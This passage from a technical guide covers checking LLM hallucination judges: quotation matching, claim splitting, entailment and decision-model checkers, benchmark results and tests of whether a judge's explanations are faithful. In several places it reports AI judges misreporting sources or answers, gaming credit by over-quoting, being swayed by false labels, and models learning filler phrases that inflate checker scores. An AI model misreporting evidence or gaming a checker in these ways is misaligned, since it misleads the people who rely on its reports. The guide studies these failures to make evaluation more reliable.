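The near match shows the weakness of a threshold. If the judge had quoted "The X200 has a two-year warranty", the quotation would also have scored 6 of 7 and passed, although it replaced the answer's figure with the manual's. A word count treats that error the same as the harmless change from "three" to "3". Semin and colleagues warn that approximate matching can introduce its own errors for this kind of reason. A sensible extra rule is to require numbers, names and negations to match exactly after the program has converted figures and number words to one form. Other differences can be left to the threshold.

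### What a match leaves open

A quotation can be exact and still misrepresent the answer. Suppose the answer had read, "The manual does not say that the X200 meets EN 60335." A judge could quote "the X200 meets EN 60335" and report that the answer makes an unsupported claim about safety, and the quotation would pass the search. A quotation can also leave out a hedge or condition. For example, "a three-year warranty" is an exact quotation from "some retailers offer a three-year warranty", which doesn't promise a warranty from the manufacturer.

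The remedy is to read at least the whole sentence around the quotation, and the sentence before it if there is a pronoun. This also allows for judges that find the right place but mark the wrong words. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined human-marked errors from six datasets, 6,461 examples in all, and tested several detectors on them. GPT-5-mini, prompted to extract hallucinated text, had an F1 score of 0.498 when scored by word and 0.691 when scored by sentence. Some of that gain is automatic, since a sentence is a larger target.

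Short quotations cause another problem when the same words occur more than once. If an answer compares two heaters and gives both a "three-year warranty", a text search can't show which one the judge was quoting. Semin and colleagues tried having the model state whether it was quoting the first occurrence, the second and so on. On an artificial task full of repeated phrases, this raised the F1 score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 42.8% to 70.1%. It made little difference on tasks where most of the phrases were unique. Asking for a longer quotation would usually identify the right passage too.

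The quotation may also have nothing to do with the complaint. A judge could quote "claims must be in writing" and then object that the answer promises free repairs. In a manual review of models' annotations, Kasner and colleagues found explanations that were irrelevant to the quoted text, and a few that described the quoted text as correct. Finally, a judge that quotes nearly the whole answer will pass every match. Blind judges in Kumar and colleagues' tests earned credit this way for errors they had not located.

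A second check is therefore needed after the text search. The full answer must entail the statement that the judge attributes to it, just as a reference must entail a claim to support it, and the judge's complaint should be rejected if it does not. A person can decide this quickly because the answer is usually short. An entailment model can sort the easy cases first, but if it sees only the quotation, the missing context may mislead it too.

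This second check becomes more important when a judge can only quote text that occurs in its input. Semin and colleagues built a method called LogitMatch that imposes this limit by restricting the model's choice of words while it writes a quotation. The method needs access to the model's internal word probabilities, which GPT-5-mini, for example, does not expose. It prevents copying errors by design, and it raised Qwen3-8B's F1 score on marking grammatical errors from 12.1% to 17.4%. On marking translation errors, which is closer to a hallucination judge's work, the score hardly changed (11.4% without the method, 11.2% with it). A judge under this restriction could no longer quote "the warranty covers free repairs". It would have to attach the complaint to words that do appear in the answer, so the text search would pass the quotation even though the complaint was still wrong.

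### Real quotations that do not cover the claim

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between exact quotation and adequate quotation. They tested fourteen models on 222 synthetic questions about four clinical guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association. For each question, they gave every model the same retrieved sections and told it to follow each clinical claim with a citation that named a section and quoted it word for word.

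A program then checked whether each quotation appeared in the section the model had named. For every claim with at least one quotation that passed, a judge model received the question, the claim and those quotations, and classified the claim as fully supported, partly supported or unsupported by them. Two authors labelled 70 cases without seeing the judge's labels. The judge agreed with them (kappa 0.858 and 0.810) about as closely as they agreed with each other (0.853).

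The table gives results for eight of the models. The third column adds quotations that passed under the relaxed rules for formatting and ellipses. The fourth covers only claims with a quotation that passed, and the last covers all claims.

| Model | Quotations exact | Exact or passed relaxed rules | Quoted claims fully supported | All claims quoted and fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.8% | 66.2% | 36.2% | 13.2% |
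| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 44.1% | 24.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 61.7% | 78.8% | 38.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.7% | 99.1% | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 76.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 37.8% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 99.1% | 33.8% | 33.1% |

The larger models rarely miscopy quotations. All but the three weak models at the top of the table passed the relaxed check on at least 94.5% of their quotations. The matching rules matter most for the weak models. About 35% of Claude Haiku 4.5's acceptable quotations differed from the source in formatting or had an ellipsis, so a strict search would have rejected them. Some of the failures may be real quotations attributed to the wrong section, because the program searched only the section the model named.

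Claude Opus 5 copied perfectly under the relaxed rules, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of the claims they accompanied. Nearly all the other claims were partially supported. One claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, and the quotation supported everything except the starting week. Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition, and such additions account for 87% of Opus's shortfalls. In the other kinds of shortfall, the claim makes a recommendation stronger than the quotation does, extends it to more people, or turns an association into a cause.

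Opus had mostly read the missing evidence but not quoted it. When another model searched the sections that Opus had read, the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that required the quotations to support every point of a claim, which improved support for most models but left a gap. The exact percentages are not very reliable, since the share of all claims that were quoted and fully supported moved by as much as 8.5 points for a single model in two repeat runs.

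These models quoted guidelines to support their own answers, whereas a judge quotes an answer to criticise it, but the four kinds of shortfall apply readily to judges too. A judge may restate "can reduce heating costs" as "reduces heating costs", or add a detail that its quotation does not contain, and then flag the stronger statement. Comparing the judge's wording with the quoted words, point by point, catches both errors.

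### How often judges misquote

No published study seems to report how often hallucination judges attribute to an answer words that it does not contain. *LEMON* reports an audit of 220 quotations that its judge, Qwen2.5-32B, took from 90 answers. All 220 matched the answers exactly, but the audit appears to cover only the quotations that remained after the system had discarded those it could not find. The audit therefore confirms that the recorded positions are correct, but it does not show how many quotations the system discarded.

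The closest evidence comes from related tasks. In the medical study, between 0% and 34% of quotations failed the relaxed check, depending on the model. An answer is usually much shorter than a set of guideline sections, so a judge may copy from it more accurately. But the passages a judge needs to quote contain errors, which models tend to correct as they copy.

Large models can also fail to quote a text exactly. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) asked models to copy the passages that supported or refuted claims in Czech and Slovak. The models often failed to copy word for word, which made their output invalid. Llama 3.1 8B produced a high proportion of correct outputs, while the far larger gpt-oss-120b did poorly.

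Verma's *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) shows judge models inventing text, though they attributed it to the reference rather than the answer. Verma gave models a passage from a court opinion or brief and the page it cited, then asked whether the page supported the passage. In the hardest cases, Verma had changed only the page number. One altered citation, for a point about judging statements in context, led to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and said the page explicitly made the point about context.

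When GPT-5 missed an altered page number, its explanation claimed about two thirds of the time that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. This proportion applies only to GPT-5's misses, not to its reports in general, but it is still a reason for caution about treating such phrases as evidence, because a judge that can misreport a page it was given can presumably misreport an answer too.

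Verma's results also suggest that a program would check quotations better than a judge model instructed to do so. In most of the hard cases, the legal passage attributed specific words to the cited page. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the words were not on the page, so a text search would have flagged them. A revised prompt told the models to check quoted words and not to write "expressly states" unless they found them. On court opinions, GPT-5 then caught 68.8% of the altered page numbers, up from 55.5%, but it also wrongly flagged 16.9% of the valid citations, up from 11.6%.

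Kasner and colleagues provide a broader error rate for models that criticise a text by quoting from it. They reviewed 216 annotations by six models from 2024 and 2025, half of them on propaganda techniques in news and half on texts generated from data such as weather forecasts. The second half is the closer comparison, since its categories include statements that the data contradict or can't confirm. Of those 108 annotations, the reviewers judged 52 correct, 14 partly correct and 26 incorrect. Another 13 marked a real problem but gave it the wrong category, and three were undecidable. Some of the incorrect ones came from misreading the data, as when a model claimed that wind-speed measurements did not exist, so misreported answers can explain only part of the total. The sample also took equal numbers from each category, so it overrepresents rare kinds of error. Human crowdworkers did no better,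 with 45.3% of their annotations correct in a similar review.

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that tests how models behave in simulated situations. According to HackerNoon's *Accelerating the Frontier*, its judge first extracts citations from the transcript and then bases its analysis on them. The article says this substantially reduces invented details but gives no measurement.

### Errors from splitting an answer into claims

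Many systems split an answer into claims before the judge gives its verdicts. A model often does the splitting, and it may also rewrite each sentence to make sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with a name. Researchers call this rewriting decontextualisation. *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (2023) recommends it for sentences that depend on their context, since a judge cannot verify "it has a two-year warranty" without knowing what "it" is.

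The rewritten claim is already a report of what the answer says, and it can be wrong before the judge sees it. These constructed examples show three ways this can happen:

| The answer | The claim after splitting | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The X200 has a three-year warranty if you register it." | The X200 has a three-year warranty. | The condition is missing. |
| "The X200 replaces the X100. It has a two-year warranty." | The X100 has a two-year warranty. | "It" now refers to the wrong heater. |
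| "The X200 has a two-year warranty. The filter needs monthly cleaning." | The two-year warranty requires monthly cleaning of the filter. | Two statements have become one that the answer never made. |

A judge that compares any of these claims with the manual may flag it correctly, but the flag will still be wrong about the answer, which didn't make that claim. The opposite error, in which the splitting model leaves out a false statement, is harder to notice. The judge can't flag a statement it isn't given, so the answer appears more accurate than it is.

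Even simple splitting affects the results. Zhang and colleagues used a program to divide each answer into sentences, without rewriting them, and a model then kept the sentences that made a clinical claim. For eleven of the fourteen models, at least 96% of sentences passed this filter. For Claude Haiku 4.5, only 345 of 792 did, so more than half of its sentences were left out of the later checks. One reason was that Haiku often put the substance of its answers inside quotations, which the program had removed.

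Judging whole sentences also tends to put several statements under one verdict. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59.3% of its claims of under 25 words but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 81.0% and 72.1%. Splitting sentences into smaller claims would show which statement lacked support, but it requires more rewriting, and each rewrite could lose a condition or misread a pronoun.

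The program must also match each quotation to a claim. When Zhang and colleagues counted each citation towards only the nearest preceding claim, 49.6% of GPT-4.1-mini's claims had a citation. When they let a citation cover up to five preceding claims, the share rose to 86.3%, because this model tended to put its citations at the end of the answer. The same ambiguity arises when a judge makes several complaints and then lists all its quotations together.

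Models in general seem to have difficulty isolating one claim in dense prose. In a pilot, Verma asked a model to alter a legal passage subtly so that one citation would no longer support it. Human reviewers found that the model often changed text unrelated to that citation. Verma suggests that a model that can't isolate a claim to alter it will probably struggle to isolate it for checking.

The safest arrangement is to store each claim with the original sentence and that sentence's position in the answer. The text search can then use the original words, while a person or an entailment model checks whether the full answer makes the rewritten claim. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the answer and look for sentences that produced no claim.

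## Checking each claim against the reference

Once a reader has confirmed that the answer makes a claim, they check whether the reference supports it, using a source of evidence other than the judge. If the reference is short, a person can read it. For long references or large numbers of claims, developers use a checker, a program that takes a claim and a reference and returns a verdict or a score. Checkers also make many mistakes. The best one on the main public benchmark had a balanced accuracy of about 79.5% in November 2026, so a checker's verdict should not automatically overrule the judge's.

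### Entailment models

An entailment model estimates the probability that a claim follows from a reference, conflicts with it, or does neither. A typical checker built on such a model splits the answer into claims, picks out the reference sentences that might bear on each claim, scores the claim against each one, and accepts the claim if the highest score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

The table applies this to the heater answer, using made-up scores. Each score is the probability that the claim follows from that sentence of the manual.

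| Claim in the answer | Manual: two-year warranty | Manual: claims in writing | Manual: clean filter monthly | Highest score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year warranty | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | Unsupported |
| Claims must be in writing | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | Supported |
| Monthly cleaning | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Supported |
| Meets EN 60335 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Unsupported |

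Some tools merge these results into one number. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes SummaC, a 2022 tool that averages the highest scores. The heater answer would get 0.49, which does not show which claims failed.

The two failed claims have almost the same score, although the manual contradicts one and doesn't mention the other. The model's separate estimate for "conflicts" would distinguish them, but many checkers discard it and return only "supported" or "unsupported". Such a checker can confirm that the judge was right to flag the warranty, but it can't confirm a judge's report that the manual contradicts the answer.

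### Small checkers trained for the task

Older entailment checkers often overlooked one fact among several in a claim and had trouble combining evidence from different sentences. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) addressed both problems by training small models on artificial examples. In one method, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim that supported the fact only when combined, then wrote a document containing all the sentences. It also wrote versions of the document that left out one of the sentences and so no longer supported the claim. For the heater's two-year warranty, the pair might be "The X200 belongs to the Comfort range" and "All Comfort heaters have a two-year warranty".

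The second method started from real documents. GPT-4 summarised part of a document in one sentence, and the researchers removed the document's sentences one at a time, checking after each removal whether the remaining text still supported the summary. They trained models on 14,000 artificial examples and 21,000 from an older entailment dataset. The best model had 770 million parameters and scored 74.7% balanced accuracy, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

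A later version with 7 billion parameters was trained on data generated by Llama-3.1-405B and outperformed much larger models. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* attributes its performance to careful preparation of the training data.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether splitting sentences into smaller claims improves the verdicts. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points, lowered their best model's by 1.4, and cost two to four times as much. They advised against it unless it clearly improves accuracy. Testing one complaint still requires a separate verdict on that part of the sentence.

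### Decision models

In 2026, several companies released decision models, which assign a probability to each permitted answer and write no text. One of the first was Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in early access on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). A developer can send Jev a manual page and a claim, ask whether the page supports the claim, and get back a probability for "yes", such as 0.93.

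In *General Decision Models* (2026), Duan, Lin and colleagues define a model that takes an input x with a finite set of permitted answers Y(x) and gives each answer y a probability p(y | x). The probabilities add up to 1, and the decision is the most probable answer. They built two such models from ordinary language models by reading the probabilities for the first word of the reply and keeping only those for permitted answers. This takes one pass through the model, or about a tenth of a second.

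On 10,938 questions from many fields, Jev was right 78.4% of the time and the best language model 80.9%. Decision models did best when the input contained the evidence, as it does in a reference check. They fell behind language models in medicine, finance and law. In a separate test, they also tended to overstate probabilities, even when they correctly picked the most likely outcome.

Overstated probabilities matter when a developer flags every claim that scores below a threshold. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, tested 13 systems on short texts for which the exact probability is known. One text describes a bag of 20 tokens, 12 of them red, so the probability of drawing red is 0.6. If a system answers 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 gives the wrong decision. For 3 of the 13 systems, decisions made this way were wrong more often than those based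 only on the average frequency of each outcome, ignoring the text.

The form of the question also affected accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna led to a wrong decision 0.1% of the time with yes-or-no questions and 16.5% of the time with multiple-choice questions about the same facts, which was worse than ignoring the text (13.9%). Another system, d1-ultra, was more accurate with yes-or-no questions at first, but in one of two reruns about 11 days later it was more accurate with multiple-choice questions, although the model's name had not changed.

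Most of the failing systems ranked the cases in roughly the right order but put the probabilities on the wrong scale. After the probabilities were rescaled using half of the labelled bags, all but one system beat the average-frequency rule on the other half with at least one form of question. These error rates do not carry over to checking claims, which is a very different task from drawing tokens, but the practical advice still applies. Zhou and colleagues advise testing the exact question on labelled examples from the task before choosing a threshold, and repeating the test when the model version or the run changes.

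### A second language model with a closed question

A general language model can also act as a checker if it gets one claim at a time and may answer only "supported" or "not supported". It then cannot object to something the answer never said, such as a promise of free repairs. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) sets up GPT-6 Astra this way, with instructions to use only the evidence supplied and to reject a claim if any important part was missing, contradicted, overstated or embellished, or had a wrong number or date.

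On 495 claims that people had labelled, Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and Astra's was 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Checking a thousand claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra. Allowing Astra more reasoning raised its score by only 0.3 points, though the prompt included an instruction not to write any reasoning in the reply.

Jev and Astra scored equally but made different errors. Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. The paper's other figures imply that Astra rejected about 27% of the supported claims and Jev about 18%. A developer who mainly wants to stop hallucinations would therefore prefer Astra, and one who mainly wants to avoid false alarms would prefer Jev.

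Checking every claim with Jev and sending only the low-confidence ones to Astra matched Astra's accuracy at about a third of the cost, but sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well. Jev's probabilities were better at separating supported from unsupported claims than at separating its own right verdicts from its wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.87 on the first task and 0.72 on the second.

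Jev's high confidence was still somewhat informative. When Do Rosario and Atef kept only the 35% of verdicts about which Jev was most confident, it accepted 2.1% of the unsupported claims in that group, but the other 65% of claims were left without a verdict. Both work for CustomGPT.ai, and their sample is so small that two runs of Jev on the same claims differed by more than Jev and Astra did.

### Where checkers stood in November 2026

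These 495 claims come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark Tang and colleagues assembled in 2024. Its "unsupported" label covers both claims that the reference text contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. The benchmark began with ten datasets and now has eleven, with 29,320 claims in its test set. Its score is the unweighted average of the balanced accuracy on each dataset, so the 358 claims in WiCE, the smallest dataset, count as much as the 16,371 in RAGTruth.

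*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives the standings on 15 November 2026. Decision models held the top five places, averaging between 78.5% and 79.5%. The table compares the leader, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, with GPT-4's results in 2024. The leader's average over the ten original datasets is calculated from its published scores.

| Dataset | Source of the claims | GPT-4, 2024 | nimble-v4-max, 2026 |
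|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries based on supplied texts | Not included | 90.5% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 83.1% | 89.0% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and their cited sources | 80.4% | 87.1% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 67.6% | 75.9% |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions written by experts | 59.2% | 60.4% |
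| Average of the ten original datasets | | 75.3% | 78.4% |
| Average of all eleven | | | 79.5% |

The average score on the original ten datasets rose by only about three points in two and a half years. Scores on WiCE and ClaimVerify rose a good deal, while scores on AggreFact-CNN and ExpertQA barely changed.

The two lowest scores have different causes. On AggreFact-CNN, one commercial decision model that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted 97% of the supported claims but caught only 37% of the unsupported ones. Each claim in this dataset is a summary of a long article, and a faulty summary often gets only one detail wrong, such as giving the wrong time or swapping two sides. A checker that judges the summary as a whole tends to accept it. The dataset also has only 57 unsupported claims, so each one moves the score by almost a full point.

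On ExpertQA, the same model accepted only 70% of the supported claims and caught only 51% of the unsupported ones. Missing context may contribute, but it probably isn't the whole reason. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims to make sense on their own, it changed 47% of the ExpertQA claims and 57% of the LFQA claims, yet checkers do well on LFQA. The subject matter may also be difficult, since experts wrote the questions.

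Neither explanation accounts for how close the ExpertQA scores are. GPT-4 and the best MiniCheck model scored about 59% in 2024, and the six leading systems of November 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. Such different models may score alike because of a problem with the dataset itself, such as errors in the human labels.

The high scores may also be inflated, because the test labels are public and any of these models may have seen them in training. A developer choosing a checker will learn more from the score on the dataset closest to their own task than from the average across datasets.

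### Combining several checkers

GauntletScore is a commercial system that combines three models, which Hobbs and Hinson call readers. Readers A and B are decision models, and Reader C is a general language model. The system breaks a claim into parts and gives each part to the readers as a closed question. It uses Readers A and B for every claim, and adds Reader C unless both classify the claim as supported with high confidence.

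A fixed rule based on Bayes' theorem then combines the answers. It starts from even odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each answer, which is how much more probable that answer would be if the claim were supported than if it were not. Ratios of 4 and 3, for example, would turn even odds into 12 to 1. The system caps each ratio so that no single answer decides the outcome, and it counts evidence from the same origin only once.

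The system is stricter about evidence against a claim, counting a contradiction only if two readers report it. If the readers still disagree, the system takes a weighted vote. In the heater example, one reader's report that the manual contradicts the three-year warranty would not be enough. For the benchmark, the system treated a claim as supported only if its verdict was "Confirmed", the highest of several levels.

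On the full test set, GauntletScore had an average balanced accuracy of 79.51% (95% interval 78.47% to 80.53%), statistically indistinguishable from nimble-v4-max's 79.45%. It beat Reader A by 1.66 points (0.80 to 2.53) and Reader B by 2.17 points (1.29 to 3.06). Much of its lead over the two readers came from AggreFact-CNN, where it scored 76.5%. Without that dataset, the leads shrink to 0.90 and 1.32 points.

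Reader C judged whole claims only in a sample of 2,992. The table shows how all four systems did on this sample, averaged over the eleven datasets.

| System | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

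Readers A and B accept about 89% of the supported claims but also a third of the unsupported ones. Reader C is much stricter. GauntletScore falls between them in strictness, and its lead of 0.37 points over Reader C could easily be chance (interval −0.66 to 1.37). A developer who already uses a strict language model would therefore gain little accuracy from the combination. The two-reader rule mainly changes the mix of errors, since GauntletScore rejects fewer supported claims than Reader C but accepts more unsupported ones.

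Agreement between readers was most useful for accepting claims. Readers A and B both confidently accepted 5,911 claims, a fifth of the total, and were right about 98.7% of them.

Hobbs and Hinson founded and own shares in Genstrata, which sells GauntletScore. They froze the system before the test, ran it once on each claim and published its verdicts, so outsiders can check the score. But they have kept the code, the prompts and the identities of the three readers secret, so nobody else can repeat the run.

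### One overall score or many small checks

A judge can also score the whole answer instead of checking claims one by one. Gharsallah and colleagues compared the two approaches using 100 questions with known answers. They had a language model paraphrase each answer and then introduce more errors at each of four levels. In an answer about American independence, the first altered version changed the date the Declaration was adopted from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and the fourth described the colonies as breaking away from Spanish rule.

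A good method should give lower scores to answers with more errors. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which here is −1 if scores always fall as errors increase and 0 if scores are unrelated to the number of errors. The general judges were six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each compared the answer with the reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5.

| Method | Kendall's tau |
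|---|---|
| General judges, one score per answer | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini, claim by claim | −0.95 |
| Open-weight model splits the answer, entailment model checks the claims | −0.94 to −0.96 |

As a judge, Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.86. When it only split the answers into claims and an entailment model checked them, the score was −0.94. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit for evaluating answers, uses a language model for both steps. The advantage therefore seems to come from checking each claim separately, whichever kind of model does it.

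Part of this advantage comes from the test's design. Each level changed a further share of the facts, and the claim-by-claim methods base their scores on the share of claims that match, which is a finer measure than a scale from 1 to 5. The experiments are unchanged from a 2025 workshop paper, so the judges were old or small by late 2026. The test also compares answers with reference answers, so it shows little about how well either approach finds evidence in a long source.

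Stronger judges do very well when both texts are short. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which models answer questions about long PDF files and cite their evidence. Before using judge models to score the results, the researchers compared the judges' decisions with human labels on two tasks. The first was to decide whether the sentences before a model's citations supported a short fact written by a person, and the second was to decide whether a model's final answer matched the correct one.

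| Judge | Facts: accuracy | Facts: kappa | Answers: accuracy | Answers: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.907 | 0.791 | 0.967 | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.966 | 0.933 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.913 | 0.779 | 0.966 | 0.932 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.915 | 0.775 | 0.960 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.954 | 0.880 | 0.973 | 0.946 |

Qwen3.6-Plus's kappa fell from 0.880 to 0.827 when it judged several facts in one request, perhaps because the facts interfered with one another. This is a reason to send a checker one claim at a time, although Feng and colleagues accepted the lower kappa to save money.

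GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had a kappa of only about 0.57 on the 495 LLM-AggreFact claims (calculated from Do Rosario and Atef's counts). The datasets and labels differ, so the gap has several possible causes. One is that the DocScope judges only had to compare short statements, whereas Astra had to find the relevant evidence in a whole document and work out what followed from it. If this explains the gap, giving a checker the right few sentences should help more than switching to a stronger model.

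### Where reference checks fail

A checker may reject a supported claim because the claim paraphrases the reference. On WiCE, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of the supported claims, while Reader A accepted 88%. AI agents reviewed 30 of GauntletScore's errors and found that it mostly rejected fair paraphrases or objected to trivial missing details, but no person checked their review. GauntletScore had the same problem on AggreFact-XSum, whose one-sentence summaries paraphrase heavily. It accepted 65% of the supported claims there, while Reader A accepted 77%. Kumar and colleagues' entailment graph also handled paraphrase poorly.

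Checking a claim sometimes requires combining several sentences of the reference. Tang and colleagues give an example from a radio interview about airline delays. One speaker reports that airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control. Another replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." A summary states that experts disagree with the airlines about both. The second speaker accepts the excuse about weather, but a checker has to read the two remarks together to detect this, and will probably miss the error if it scores each sentence separately.

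Evidence can also be spread over several documents. MiniCheck accepts a claim if at least one document supports it, so it would reject "The X200 has a longer warranty than the X100" if each heater's warranty appears only in its own manual. Joining the two manuals into one reference solves this problem.

GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the reference. On the test set, it wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. Because unsupported claims are rarer, the two rates are nearly equal: 0.47% of all supported claims and 0.45% of all unsupported ones. Comparing numerals directly goes wrong when the answer has converted or combined figures. For example, a warranty of "24 months" matches a manual that gives "two years", and a correct total may appear nowhere in the reference. Code should do the conversion or the sum before the checker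 compares the results.

Reader A's balanced accuracy fell from 80.2% for documents under 200 words to 74.7% for those of 800 words or more, and GauntletScore's fell from 81.0% to 77.4%. The mix of datasets differs between these length ranges, so length may not be the only cause.

Tang and colleagues rewrote claims to supply missing context, which changed between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the dataset. Checkers did no better on the rewritten claims, perhaps because the document usually makes it clear what "it" or "the company" refers to. But a reference that discusses two similar products doesn't make this clear. For example, a checker given "It has a two-year warranty" and a manual for two heaters may accept the claim because the wrong heater has that warranty.

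Gharsallah and colleagues cite work by Ramprasad and Wallace, who found that adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to a text raised the scores it got from specialised checkers such as MiniCheck. The phrases had less effect on scores from language models. A developer who trains a model to score well on such a checker could end up teaching it to write these phrases.

### When the judge and the checker disagree

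The counts from do Rosario and Atef show how much a second opinion helps. The table is calculated from those counts and treats GPT-6 Astra as the judge and Jev as the checker. Astra answered a closed question, so it is only a stand-in for a judge that writes a full report.

| Judge | Checker | Claims | Unsupported according to human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 190 | 148 (78%) |
| Flags | Accepts | 59 | 22 (37%) |
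| Accepts | Flags | 16 | 4 (25%) |
| Accepts | Accepts | 230 | 24 (10%) |

If the checker accepts a claim that the judge flagged, the flag is more likely wrong than right, but discarding all such flags would have missed 22 hallucinations. People labelled 40% of these claims as unsupported. In material with fewer hallucinations, a smaller share of the flags in every row would be correct.

It makes sense to look for the cause of a disagreement before deciding which verdict to accept:

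1. Confirm that the judge and the checker had the same claim, with the sentences around it, and the same complete reference.
2. Compare their instructions. A judge told to report only contradictions will accept an absent claim that the checker flags, and both can be right.
3. Look for the evidence. If the judge reports a contradiction, find the reference sentence that conflicts with the claim. If it reports an absence, search the reference for the claim's main terms and their synonyms.
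4. Split the claim and check each part against the passages found in step 3 along with their neighbouring sentences. Use code for dates, units and sums.
5. If the verdicts still differ, have a person read those passages and decide. Until then, treat the claim as unresolved.

Suppose the answer about the X200 gives its warranty as 24 months. The judge flags this because "24" does not appear in the manual, but the checker accepts it. Step 3 finds the sentence about two years, and step 4 converts the units, so the flag is wrong. Now suppose the answer states that the X200 has a longer warranty than the X100. The judge accepts this, but the checker flags it. Step 1 shows that only the judge had the X100 manual, so the checker needs to run again with both manuals.

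How to handle an unresolved claim depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A company might remove an unresolved statement about electrical safety from an answer but leave in one about the colour of the heater.

Someone should also read a random sample of the claims on which the judge and the checker agree, including those that both accepted. Astra and Jev gave the same verdict on 420 of the 495 claims, and 66 of those shared verdicts were wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would both have been wrong on only about 22 claims.

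## Whether the judge's reasons and confidence match its verdict

Suppose a judge flags a claim that a heater has a three-year warranty, explains that the manual gives two years, and reports a confidence of 0.95. Readers can use the explanation to check the flag against the manual. The confidence score is informative only if the judge's flags at 0.95 are right more often than its other flags.

A judge's explanation can also be a rationalisation, meaning that it gives plausible reasons that did not produce the verdict. Reading the explanation won't reveal this, so researchers test for it indirectly. They change something that should not affect the verdict, ask the judge again in a different way, or compare one part of its report with another.

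### The same summaries under different labels

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether labels that carry no evidence can sway a judge. They call a judge cue-invariant if its ranking and its explanation stay the same when such cues change and the texts do not. Let X be the texts, C the cues, r the ranking, e the explanation and φ any measurable property of the explanation. Cue invariance then requires:

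- Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X), so the cues do not affect how likely each ranking is;
- E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X], so the cues do not affect the explanation on average.

A judge that fails this cue invariance test is responding to something other than the evidence. The researchers treat cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanations, because a judge may pass the test and still give unfaithful ones.

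Five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In the main experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries, using different words for the same content. The judges saw the pairs without labels, with "true" labels that attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to a traditional program, with those labels swapped, and with credible-looking badges that meant nothing. The "true" label on summary 2 was false, since a language model wrote both. The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons.

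| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels, the judges split almost evenly. They never called a tie, although the prompt allowed it and two human annotators called more than 90 of 100 sampled pairs ties. Adding labels of any kind shifted the verdicts substantially. The result for swapped labels is puzzling, because a judge that simply favoured the "language model" label should have shifted to summary 2. The paper describes this result as negligible anchoring in one place and strong anchoring in another. The counts don't show why the labels changed the verdicts. In a fifth condition, the judges saw swapped labels first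 and then the "true" ones, and they revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts.

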